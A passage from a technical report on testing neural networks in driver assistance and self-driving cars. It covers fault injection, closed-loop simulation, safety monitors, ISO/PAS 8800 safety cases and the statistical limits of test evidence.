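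The experiment is small, and its results vary widely. With 40 per cent of the weights set to zero, the networks trained on altered images averaged 70 per cent accuracy on undisturbed digits, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs. Setting a fifth of all weights to zero is also very different from flipping a single bit, which at worst makes one weight enormous. The result is evidence against assuming that stable networks also tolerate faults, but it does not show that stable driving networks are more vulnerable to particle strikes.

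*Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) also concludes that training against worst-case inputs harms fault tolerance, but its evidence is indirect. On CIFAR-10, such training widened the gap between training and test accuracy from about 9 to 17 percentage points, which the paper treats as a sign of lower fault tolerance. A network can generalize worse without being more vulnerable to flipped bits, so this result adds little evidence for that conclusion.

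Tolerance to one kind of weight fault may not carry over to another. *NeuralFuse* trains an additional network to restore the accuracy of a network with bit errors. When trained against a fixed number of flipped bits, the additional network did not restore accuracy satisfactorily under random bit errors at a rate of 1 per cent.

There is no evidence yet on whether driving networks that tolerate input disturbances also tolerate faults in their weights. Munir leaves the link between sensor noise and damaged weights to future work. An experiment could measure how large an input disturbance and how many bit flips each of several dozen driving networks tolerates, then check whether the two rankings agree. Without such results, an engineer who needs evidence of stability has to disturb the inputs, even if the network has tolerated weight faults well.

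## Testing the disturbed component in the vehicle

A test of the network alone can show that a fault changed a distance estimate by 2 metres, but not whether the car would have crashed. Other software smooths the network's outputs and turns them into steering and braking, and the car's movement then changes what the camera records. A closed-loop test includes this whole cycle.

### One missed detection or ten in a row

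Suppose a car drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its network processes 20 camera images a second. The car covers 1.25 metres per image. The software starts braking when the obstacle is 45 metres away, and the car, decelerating at 8 m/s², needs 39.1 metres to stop. The example ignores brake delays.

| Missed detections | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
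| None | 45 m | Stops 5.9 m before the obstacle |
| One, at 45 m | 43.75 m | Stops 4.7 m before the obstacle |
| Ten in a row, from 45 m | 32.5 m | Hits the obstacle at 37 km/h |
| Ten in a row, from 100 m | 45 m | Stops 5.9 m before the obstacle |

Each miss changes the output completely, from "obstacle" to "empty road", yet only one of these cases ends in a crash. The outcome also depends on speed and traffic. At 10 m/s, the car travels 5 metres during ten missed images instead of 12.5. If the obstacle is a car ahead travelling at the same speed, the gap does not shrink.

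Driving software often includes a tracking filter, which predicts each object's next position and keeps the object for a while if the network misses it. Suppose the filter keeps an object through five missed images, then drops it and needs three new detections to accept it again. A single miss has no effect. If the network misses the obstacle in ten images in a row, starting at 45 metres, the car brakes for a quarter of a second based on the predicted position, releases the brakes when the filter drops the object, and brakes again at the third new detection. It hits the obstacle at 21 km/h.

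If one new detection had been enough to trigger braking, the car would have stopped 19 centimetres before the obstacle. Requiring three detections protects against braking for objects that do not exist, but here the car travelled 2.3 metres further while waiting for the two extra images.

The duration of an error also matters for steering. A lane-centring controller steers until the measured distance from the lane centre is zero. If one image shows the lane centre 1 metre too far to the left, the next correct image cancels the steering command 0.05 seconds later. If every image shows it 0.3 metres too far to the left, the controller holds the car 0.3 metres off centre. Feedback cannot correct this error because the controller relies on the faulty measurement.

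### The parts of a closed-loop injection test

A closed-loop injection test needs five parts:

- a simulator that computes the road, the traffic and the car's motion, and produces the sensor data
- the driving software, which returns steering, throttle and brake commands
- an injector that changes data at a chosen point, such as the camera image, a weight or the list of detected objects
- a trigger that starts the fault at a chosen time or in a chosen situation
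- a hazard measure, such as a collision, a lane departure or the smallest distance to another vehicle

The tester compares each disturbed run with a reference run, as in the battery campaign. But once the fault has changed the car's path, the camera records different images, so comparing the network's outputs image by image no longer isolates the effect of the fault, and the tester compares paths and hazards instead. Simulated traffic and timing can also vary between runs even without a fault, so one reference run may not be enough.

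AVFI, an early framework, connected an AI driver to the open-source simulator CARLA. According to *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026), it measured traffic violations after faults in sensors, communication paths, actuators and perception software. Kayotee, another framework for testing self-driving cars with injected faults, followed in 2019. That year, Bayesian fault injection used a learned model to choose faults that were likely to be dangerous, since most random faults have no effect.

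### Searching for the two most harmful bits

OpenPilot is open-source driver assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected OpenPilot to CARLA and flipped bits in its network's weights. Their method, STAFI, flips two bits because standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. Driving software of this kind has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so STAFI narrows the search in two steps.

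STAFI first gives each weight w the score (g × w)², where g is the slope of the error in the predicted path with respect to that weight, and keeps the 100 weights with the highest scores. It then flips the candidate bits one at a time and measures, on recorded drives, how far the predicted path moves in the harmful direction, which is forwards for unintended acceleration and to one side for a steering fault. It keeps the bit with the largest effect and repeats the search for a second bit.

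The trigger starts faults at risky moments. It starts an acceleration fault when the car is closing in on the one ahead and the headway (the distance between them divided by the car's own speed) is below a threshold such as 2.5 seconds, which is 39 metres at the test speed of 35 mph. It starts a steering fault when the car is moving fast enough and is close to the edge of its lane.

Zhao and colleagues tested four scenarios: a bend, a car ahead that slows down, one that stops and one that cuts in. They ran each scenario 20 times with each of five fault types, for a total of 400 runs of up to a minute each. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each hazard or collision.

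| Flipped bits | Start of the fault | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Risky moment | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, in the 20 highest-scoring weights | Random | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Chosen by STAFI | Random | 31 | 68 | 21.5 | 59 |
| Chosen by STAFI | Risky moment | 42.25 | 76 | 24.5 | 61 |

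Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazard-inducing faults as the best alternative. This figure matches the ratio of the summed hazard columns, 118.25 to 4, which counts a run twice if it had both hazards. Most of the gain came from the choice of bits. Waiting for a risky moment to inject the faults raised the sum only from 99 to 118.25, although the random start times already fell in a period when the car was close to the one ahead. The alternatives flipped only sign bits, while STAFI could choose exponent bits, so some of its advantage may come from this freedom and not from the search.

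A fault that steered the car to the right caused a lane departure in every run, with a time to hazard of 1.32 seconds, which leaves a supervising driver very little time to react. The attack also worked on a newer OpenPilot version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, where acceleration faults caused forward collisions in 27.5 per cent of runs. These are worst-case results and do not measure how often a particle strike would cause a crash. Faults in randomly chosen bits caused no collisions.

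### Ranking faults on still images first

One closed-loop run takes much longer than running the network on a few images. Hegde and colleagues calculate that testing one fault in each of 7.94 million weights in the YOLOP network, across nine driving scenarios, would take at least 264,000 hours, or about 30 years on one computer. Their two-stage method, TIARA, reduced this time by a factor of about 40. Munir also tested YOLOP with damaged weights.

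In the first stage, Hegde and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of each weight, ran the network on three still images per scenario and measured how far the estimated lane centre moved. In the second stage, they ran the 1,000 most harmful faults per scenario in a closed loop, each for 23 simulated seconds. Each scenario paired a straight road, a bend or a car changing lanes with daylight, night or rain. If "most significant bit" meant the sign bit, which normally comes first, they left out the highest exponent bit, which is far more damaging to flip.

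Many of the 9,000 closed-loop runs showed disturbed steering, but the car rarely left its lane. In night runs where another car changed lanes, about 70 per cent of the faults pushed the steering angle past 1.5 times its reference value. The car left its lane in three of the night runs, compared with two in daylight and nine in rain. In one run, the steering angle jumped to 45 times its normal value before the controller brought the car back.

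The paper reports critical failures in 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of runs, which fits 1,000 runs for each type of weather. If the counts cover all three roads, there were 3,000 runs per type and the share is 0.07 to 0.3 per cent.

The low failure rate may be largely due to the car's low speed of 12 km/h. The car moved only 17 centimetres between images, so the controller had many chances to correct an error. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. Their reported peak sideways accelerations of up to 13.9 m/s² look odd, because a car driving at 12 km/h on a circle with a radius of 5 metres reaches only 2.2 m/s². The peaks may be brief artefacts of the simulation.

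They also tested an emergency lane-keeping function at 60 km/h. The car drifted sideways at 0.3 m/s, and the function was meant to steer it back when it came within 0.5 metres of the line. If the network overestimates the car's distance to the line by half a metre, the function activates only when the car reaches the line. Two of the faults ranked as harmful took the car out of its lane, and none of those ranked as minor did.

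### How often recorded data and closed-loop tests disagree

How often TIARA's two stages agreed depends on what counts as dangerous. Only 14 of the 9,000 highest-ranked faults made the car leave its lane, so by that measure the stages disagreed on more than 99 per cent of them. They agreed far more often when dangerous meant a sharp steering movement, especially in the scenarios with another car.

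The more serious disagreement would be a fault that looks harmless on recorded images but makes the car crash. Hegde and colleagues tested 600 faults in a closed loop in daylight, 200 each with a large effect, a small effect and no effect on the still images. The peak sideways acceleration was at least 5.7 m/s² in the first group and below 0.5 m/s² in the other two. Testing on still images therefore seems to have missed nothing serious in this sample. But by the 3/n rule, 200 runs without a dangerous fault only show that the share of dangerous faults is probably below 1.5 per cent, or about 119,000 of 7.94 million.

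STAFI's results show that the measure used to select faults on recorded data matters. Weights that scored high for their effect on path accuracy caused few hazards when their signs were flipped at random. Bits chosen for moving the path in a specific harmful direction caused many, and STAFI also chose these bits on recorded drives. A sensible procedure is to rank faults on recorded data with a measure close to the hazard, then run the worst ones and a random sample of the rest in a closed loop.

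### Falsifying what the network reports

A tester can check how the control software responds to bad perception by leaving out the network and falsifying the list of objects it would report. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a simulated car crossing a one-way street between five cars with right of way. They took the positions of these cars from the simulator, added ordinary sensor error and inserted one of six false perceptions before the data reached the controller. They ran 8,695 crossings without false perceptions and 9,661 with the injector on.

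The table compares the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. In the reference runs, the odds were about 1 to 80.

| False perception | What the controller receives | Odds compared with the reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car is missing | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | All cars in a sector of 40 to 60 degrees are missing | 4.92 times |
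| Angular drift | All positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Delay | Positions are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Distances are wrong by up to 100 per cent | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

The individual results behind the averages differ widely. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A rotation of 25 degrees to the right multiplied them by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. When the false perception concerned the third crossing car, the odds fell to about a quarter of the reference value. These results depend on the positions and speeds of the cars at this intersection, so the ranking may not apply at another.

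The reported 3.86-fold increase in the odds over the reference runs also understates the danger of a "permanent" fault, because on average only about 18 per cent of the runs in this category contained a fault. At the start of each run, the program chose at random whether to activate the fault, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. If the runs without an active fault crashed as rarely as the reference runs, roughly one in five of the runs with an active fault ended in a collision.

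The distance results do not fit this description. In the runs labelled permanent, the smallest distance to another car was on average 1.73 metres shorter than the 8.62 metres in the reference runs. Even if the distance had been zero whenever a fault was active, the average could have fallen by only about 1.57 metres. Unless the program worked differently from the description, something else must have changed when the injector was switched on, perhaps the time the computer needed for each cycle. Testers can avoid this problem by leaving the injector on during reference runs without injecting any faults. Comparisons among the six types are less affected, because the injector was on for all of them.

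### Comparing test generators

The developers of these methods for choosing which faults to run judge success differently. Zhao and colleagues count hazards, while Hegde and colleagues emphasize the computing time saved. Benkendorf and colleagues derived common measures for any application from ISO 26262: how a generator's test cases are distributed, how critical their effects are and how much they cover. They published the measures as an open-source tool and tried it on a system modelled on industrial practice.

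A generator can do well on one measure and badly on another. STAFI finds critical faults but covers only 100 weights. TIARA's first stage covers every weight, but only one bit in each. Random sampling finds few critical faults, but it is the only one of the three that gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Engineers may also learn less from 50 crashes caused by variants of the same fault than from five unrelated crashes.

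Hegde and colleagues compared TIARA with random sampling, using 1,692 faults for each. When another car changed lanes in daylight, 3.37 per cent of TIARA's faults disturbed the steering critically, against 3.29 per cent of the random ones. TIARA's main advantage was that it took 33 hours instead of 56, because it skipped the layers in which no fault had affected the still images. The 33 hours appear to exclude the time spent on the still images.

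### From the simulator to the road

All of these collisions and lane departures happened in simulators, and different simulators can give widely different results, as they did for synthetic snow in the tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues. A failure rate from a single simulator is therefore a poor predictor of the failure rate on the road.

Hegde and colleagues used SCANeR, a commercial simulator for the car industry, because they say CARLA and similar tools often oversimplify how a vehicle moves. They also repeated ten faults in a hardware-in-the-loop test, which combines real control computers with a simulated world. The network ran on an embedded computer designed for vehicles and the controller on a second machine. Both set-ups produced two lane departures, although the harmful faults caused about 19 per cent more steering on the real hardware. Ten runs are a small sample, and the simulator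 still supplied the images and the car's motion.

Skoglund and colleagues say that virtual tests need validation against real data. An engineer could drive a few scenarios on a test track with the same injected faults as in the simulator, for example by deleting ten camera images as the car approaches a soft dummy vehicle. If the car starts braking at the same point as in the simulator and stops at about the same distance from the dummy, the simulator is more credible for similar scenarios, but only slightly more credible for different ones, such as heavy rain at night.

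### What a safety monitor can catch

Nobody can find every dangerous fault in advance, so engineers often add a simpler component that can overrule the network. Skoglund and colleagues, for example, propose a safety monitor for the battery charge estimator. The monitor can block an estimate outside the safe range. It contains no machine learning and receives voltage and temperature but not current.

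Engineers can then place the strictest safety requirements on the monitor, which is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level. But Skoglund and colleagues stress that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise, the network must still meet some of the safety requirements.

Suppose the monitor calculates a rough charge level from the voltage and blocks any estimate that differs from that level by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows what this monitor would block.

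| Fault | Does the monitor catch it? |
|---|---|
| A stuck bit in the network's own copy of the voltage | Yes, if the estimate moves by more than the limit, because the monitor still has the true voltage |
| A voltage sensor stuck at 3.7 volts during charging | Probably not, because the network and the monitor receive the same false reading |
| A current sensor that reads twice the true value | Only if the estimate moves far enough to conflict with the voltage |
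| An estimate 8 points too low | No, if the monitor's own calculation is accurate |
| A frozen estimate | Only after the true charge has changed enough |

A second, independent voltage sensor would help with the stuck sensor. A tighter limit would catch smaller errors but would also block more correct estimates, since voltage alone indicates the charge only roughly. Driving software can have the same weakness when its warnings rely on the network they are supposed to check. Zhao and colleagues report that bit flips in the network could also delay or suppress OpenPilot's hazard warnings.

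The monitor's intervention can itself be unsafe. Stopping the charger is usually safe, but blocking the steering commands on a motorway is unsafe unless a driver or a second system takes over immediately.

### Injecting faults to test the monitor

To test the monitor, the tester does not have to wait for the network to fail. A campaign could include these tests:

- replace the network's output with values just inside and just outside the permitted range
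- disturb a sensor signal before it reaches both the network and the monitor
- hold the monitor's own output at "safe" and see whether any other check notices
- run the system without faults and count false alarms

The detection rate should count only faults that would cause a hazard without the monitor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 injected faults would lead to overcharging and the monitor catches 45 of them. Its detection rate is 90 per cent, although a supplier could truthfully say that 99.5 per cent of the injected faults ended safely.

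The monitor also has to react in time. In the braking example, the car had 5.9 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.24 seconds. A monitor that needs five images to detect the missing obstacle takes 0.25 seconds, which is too late.

Skoglund and colleagues list fault injection as a way to test checks that compare redundant inputs or different sensors. They have not yet tested their own monitor, so it is not known how many of the 372 stuck-bit faults it would stop.

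### Glare, fog and dust on public roads

A camera-based driver assistance system also has to detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough. In March 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla classes as partial driving automation. According to the regulator, FSD's "degradation detection system" fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The analysis covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

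NHTSA began with a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the impaired view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to the 2026 filing, as quoted in Briefly's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*.

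Tesla's update to the detection system might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. NHTSA asked for information about the update's effect and Tesla's testing.

These documents describe a suspected defect. They give no failure rate, because nobody has counted the drives in which FSD encountered glare or dust and warned the driver in time. But they show why a test should record the warning as well as the network's output. A tester could gradually thicken simulated dust and note when the network first misses a pedestrian and when the driver gets a warning. At 25 m/s, a driver who needs 4 seconds to take over travels 100 metres in that time, so the warning has to come well before the network stops detecting the pedestrian.

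## What a passed test supports in a safety case, and what it does not

Car makers bring their test results together in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of new United Nations rules, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The car maker states a claim, presents test results, calculations and records as evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assessor, ideally someone outside the development team, then judges whether it does.

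### A safety case for the emergency brake

The stability requirement for the distance estimator from the earlier sections allows the estimate to rise by at most 0.75 metres when each pixel value changes by up to 0.02. The main claim in its safety case might be that, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the remaining risk of braking too late because of a wrong estimate is acceptable. This claim depends on six smaller ones.

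| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car can still stop if a disturbance makes the estimate 0.75 metres too long | Braking calculation, closed-loop tests |
| Without a disturbance, the estimate is at most 0.8 metres too long | Accuracy tests |
| Disturbances in these conditions change no pixel value by more than 0.02 | Camera data sheet, recordings from the road |
| Such disturbances raise the estimate by at most 0.75 metres | Random tests, guided search, proofs |
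| The car recognizes other conditions and responds safely | Tests of the monitor and the driver warning |
| The car contains the network that the testers used | Version records, runs on the car's own chip |

Stability tests support only the fourth claim. The third claim is false when a raindrop changes a few hundred pixels by 0.5, and even a perfect stability result then provides no evidence about how the car will behave. An assessor who receives only a robustness report has to ask for evidence for the claims in the other five rows.

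### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of the evidence

ISO/PAS 8800 contains no general pass mark for robustness. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for an argument that each project has to write on its own. The argument is meant to show "the absence of unreasonable risk", according to ISO's description of the document's scope.

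Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI, lists many of the individual requirements. Several concern test evidence directly:

- Every test case for a component needs pass and fail criteria.
- Engineers must test the component both alone and as part of the integrated system.
- The tests must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input domain.
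- Verification must also give confidence that the system has no unintended functions.
- If the system meets a requirement in only part of the input domain, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system.
- Engineers must assess how differences between the development computer and the car's hardware could affect safety.

Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, applies the document to a network that recognizes traffic signs. He derives the network's requirements from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The network must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the images that show one within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. He combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. To meet the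 robustness requirement, the network must maintain that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. In the reported test, the chosen network met this requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

An assessor could accept these numbers and still question the argument, because a 95 per cent detection rate per image does not show how many signs the car misses completely. At 50 km/h and 30 images a second, the car records about 170 images of a sign over the last 80 metres, so failing to detect it in eight scattered images would hardly matter. But a network that misses one sign in 20 completely and detects all the others in every image also reaches 95 per cent. If the car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it fails to detect five of them. The test needs to count the signs missed completely as well as the images in which a sign is missed.

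The haze result has a different weakness. The requirement covers fog up to "high", but Hawkins doesn't say which haze level that is. If "high" means 0.7, a network that passes only up to 0.5 has failed. He also wants the network to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but reports no human score for comparison. His example is deliberately simplified and covers a single round of development, not a finished safety case, so a real project would need to settle both points.

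ISO (2026) began a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases in June, which may provide fuller examples.

Safety cases are also becoming a legal requirement for self-driving cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case. One of the legal texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft in October 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the parties to the agreement have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that guidance on structuring the safety case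 is due to go before the forum in November, and that China's mandatory standard for automated driving applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### Disturbances nobody listed

Hawkins's six features do not include a tilted camera, a late image or snow, so his robustness result is not evidence about them. The engineers may handle some of these conditions elsewhere, as in his example, where software can reject images from a damaged camera before they reach the network. The assessor needs to see where the safety case deals with each condition.

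No list of disturbances is complete, but engineers can estimate how likely they are to meet one that is not on it. Suppose test cars record 1,000 events in which something disturbed the image, and engineers sort them by cause. If 12 causes appear exactly once, the chance that the next event has a new cause is roughly 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 per cent. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it holds only if later driving resembles the recorded driving. An estimate based only on summer driving will be too low for the rest of the year.

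A detector for unfamiliar images gives some further protection. But Goldman and Tsotsos point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) that a car on a highway cannot pause its perception until the images look familiar again. Developers also have to evaluate the detector on test images, which may leave out the same conditions as the images they used for the network.

### Combinations of conditions

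A search or proof around one image covers only inputs close to that image. Engineers can therefore divide the input domain into regions and test enough images in each. ISO/PAS 8800 supports this approach by calling for test cases that represent groups of equivalent inputs and the boundaries between them.

The number of regions grows quickly. Three of Hawkins's features have four levels and three have three levels, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than 1 per cent of stop signs in every combination, testers would need 300 independent images of stop signs for each combination, with no misses, or 518,400 images in total. The data set in his example has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign.

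About 20 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of levels at least once, which cuts the number of images to 6,000. However, these tests may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined. Hawkins gives fog with an obscured sign in low light as an example of a combination that testers should add after talking to experts. A sensible safety case would therefore include tests of all pairs and of the combinations that worry experts, and would list the combinations left untested.

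### Stable but wrong

Suppose the car ahead is 30 metres away and the network estimates 35 metres, whatever permitted disturbance the tester applies. The network passes the stability test, but the car will brake 5 metres too late if the error persists. The accuracy tests in the second row of the safety case should catch this error if they use the same kinds of scene.

Separate scores for accuracy and stability do not show exactly how often a classifier is both correct and stable. If it is correct on 95 per cent of images and stable on 95 per cent, it could be both on anywhere from 90 to 95 per cent. The assessor should ask for the combined figure and for the images on which the classifier is stable but wrong. Those errors deserve special attention because slight changes from one image to the next will not correct them.

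### Test images and the road

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that developers will never have enough images to show how well a network performs in the real world, because of how people collect them. People favour search results, good light and convenient places, and networks usually score better on such collections than on new ones. A larger collection made in the same way has the same bias.

For a test set much smaller than the population of possible images, their formula for the typical error in the measured accuracy becomes

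error² ≈ ρ² × (N / n) × σ²

Here N is the number of possible images, n is the number tested, and σ² describes how much the result varies between images (at most 1/4 if each answer is either right or wrong). The correlation ρ measures how strongly the choice of images favours easy or hard ones. With N = 10²⁰, a million test images and σ² = 1/4, a ρ of 10⁻⁸ produces an error of 5 percentage points, which is about the typical error from testing a hundred images chosen at random. Testers cannot calculate ρ from the test set, so they cannot tell how large the error is.

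Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that testers would need half of all possible images to get the error down to 5 points, but their calculation does not support this. They calculate that a test on that many images would also have an error of 5 points if ρ were 0.1. Their own upper limit for ρ in small samples, however, is about √(n/N), or 10⁻⁷ for the million images above, so ρ cannot be 0.1 in a test that small. Their broader warning still holds, because even the tiny correlations that are possible can ruin the estimate.

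A car maker is better placed to collect a random sample than someone who gathers photographs from the web. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if X-rays change little over time. By the same reasoning, a fleet of cars that save images at random moments provides a random sample of the fleet's driving. That sample no longer represents the car's driving conditions when the maker sells the car in another country. Hawkins's images come from German roads, while his car has to recognize signs on British ones. His engineers remove irrelevant German signs, but most of the remaining signs still stand on the right-hand side of the road.

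Engineers can also correct a known imbalance in the test images. Suppose a fifth of driving happens at night but only a twentieth of the test images show night. The network fails on 1 per cent of night images and 0.1 per cent of daytime ones. The test then gives a failure rate of 0.145 per cent, about half the true 0.28 per cent. Weighting the night and daytime results by their real shares of driving removes this error. It does not correct a bias within the night images, such as too many well-lit streets.

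### Failure rates too low to test

Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. ISO 26262 sets a target of this size for random hardware failures at ASIL D, but not for a network that misreads an image. The figure still shows roughly how reliable people expect the most critical parts of a car to be.

By the 3/n rule, testers would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure to support a rate of at most one failure per 100 million hours with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. Random tests on stored images do not avoid the problem, because successive images are not independent tests.

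A safety case can support very low failure rates only by combining evidence about separate parts of the system. Suppose the network fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses no more than one in 10,000 of these failures. If the two fail independently, a dangerous failure goes uncaught at most once in 100 million hours. Testers could support the first number with 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous failure, and the second with 30,000 realistic injected failures that the monitor catches. Borg and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind, in which the monitor is assigned the high ASIL and the function it supervises needs only ordinary quality management.

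The weak point is the assumption that the network and the monitor fail independently. If 1 per cent of the network's failures happen in fog that also blinds the monitor, both fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 100 times the target.

Disturbance tests are more useful than extra mileage for checking whether the network and the monitor fail independently. Testers can apply the same fog to both and count how often they fail together, to look directly for shared causes that would make it invalid to multiply their failure probabilities.

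### When the network or the camera changes

A test result applies only to one set of weights, running on one kind of hardware with images from one kind of camera. Engineers often change one of these after testing, for instance by converting the network from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers to make it faster.

If a network is compressed after testing, part of the old evidence may still apply. Suppose the compressed network's output differs from the original's by at most η for every input in the domain, including disturbed ones. If a disturbance changes the original's output by at most ε, it then changes the compressed network's output by at most ε + 2η. The factor of 2 is there because the outputs for the undisturbed and the disturbed image can each shift by η, in opposite directions. If testers showed a limit of 0.70 metres and the car needs 0.75, η can be at most 2.5 centimetres. Comparing the two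 networks on a few thousand images gives an estimate of η but doesn't prove it, because the largest difference may occur on an image that wasn't tested.

Tests passed before retraining usually can't support claims about the retrained network, because the new weights may make it behave differently on any input. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a separate subclause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

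A new camera changes both the images and the noise and blur the tester must inject. Hawkins's example collects data with a different camera from the one in the car, and justifies this by their comparable performance and identical resolution. It also starts training from a network built for an autonomous truck. In workshops held by Borg and colleagues, engineers from car and truck makers asked how useful data from a car's low camera would be for a truck. That question remains even when the cameras' resolutions match. A tester could check directly by recording the same few hundred scenes with both cameras and comparing the network's outputs.

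### What the remedies cost

Hawkins expects a failed test to send engineers back to an earlier step. They might refine the requirements, add data, change the design or agree that the system may operate only up to a certain level of fog. He doesn't describe the drawbacks of these options, but earlier experiments and the emergency brake example give some idea of them.

Adding disturbed images to the training data is often the first thing to try. In the simulator tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, this improved lane keeping in fog but made steering less smooth in most conditions. It can also harm performance under disturbances that the engineers left out. For example, training with noise made performance in fog worse.

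Training for worst-case stability reduces accuracy more. Ladner and colleagues reported proofs for two CIFAR-10 networks, and the one with four times the tolerance was 26 percentage points less accurate on undisturbed images. These were small general photographs, however, not road scenes.

Engineers can instead build the network so that its slopes cannot exceed a limit. For the distance estimate, a limit of 37.5 metres per unit of pixel value guarantees that the network meets the stability requirement. It also means that if two images differ by no more than 0.1 in any pixel, their estimates can differ by at most 3.75 metres. At dusk, a dark car that moves 5 metres closer might change no pixel by more than 0.1. The network could not then lower its estimate by the 4 metres that the earlier response requirement specifies. The loss of accuracy depends on how many such low-contrast scenes the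 input domain contains, so engineers have to measure it on their own data.

Restricting the operating conditions reduces availability instead of accuracy. If the function switches off in fog and fog is present in 2 per cent of driving hours, someone who drives 400 hours a year loses it for eight of them, possibly when it would help most. A lower speed limit in fog may be better. In the braking example, 0.75 metres were left for disturbances at 50 km/h, but the same calculation leaves about 5.4 metres at 40 km/h. The network may then tolerate far denser fog, although the affected stretch takes 25 per cent longer to drive. Both restrictions depend on the car recognizing the fog in time, and US regulators doubt that Tesla's system does this reliably.

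False alarms from a monitor can also make the function unavailable. If the monitor checks 30 images a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm an hour. Requiring three rejections in a row would remove most of these, but at 50 km/h, waiting for the two extra images uses up more than the whole allowance for disturbances. Smoothing the output can also reduce its accuracy. In the battery comparison, the Kalman filter steadied the estimate but raised its average error by about 19 per cent.

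A passed test is also weaker evidence when many networks have attempted it. In Hawkins's process, engineers train many candidate networks and choose among them. If 20 candidates are all slightly too unreliable and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, assuming the results are independent. Hawkins therefore has people outside the development team create a separate data set for the final verification. The protection is lost once anyone uses that data set to choose the next version.

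### Questions to ask of a robustness report

- Which version of the network did the testers use, on which chip and with which camera? Does the car on sale have the same three?
- Who set the limits for the disturbance and the output change, and did they do so before seeing any results?
- What does each severity level mean in physical terms, such as metres of visibility or degrees of tilt?
- Which disturbances did the engineers consider but leave out, and where else does the safety case deal with them?
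- How did the engineers choose the test images, and how often does each condition occur where customers will drive?
- How many independent scenes do the images show?
- What is the result in the worst region of the input domain, and how many tests does it rest on?
- Did anyone search for the worst case, and could that search find a failure that someone had planted on purpose?
- On what share of the inputs was the output both correct and stable?
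- Did the training data contain the same types of disturbance as the test, or even the same images?
- How many earlier versions failed, and did the testers use fresh data after each failure?
- Which single cause could make the network and its monitor fail together, and has anyone injected it?
- What does the car do outside the tested conditions, and how many metres does it travel before it does it?
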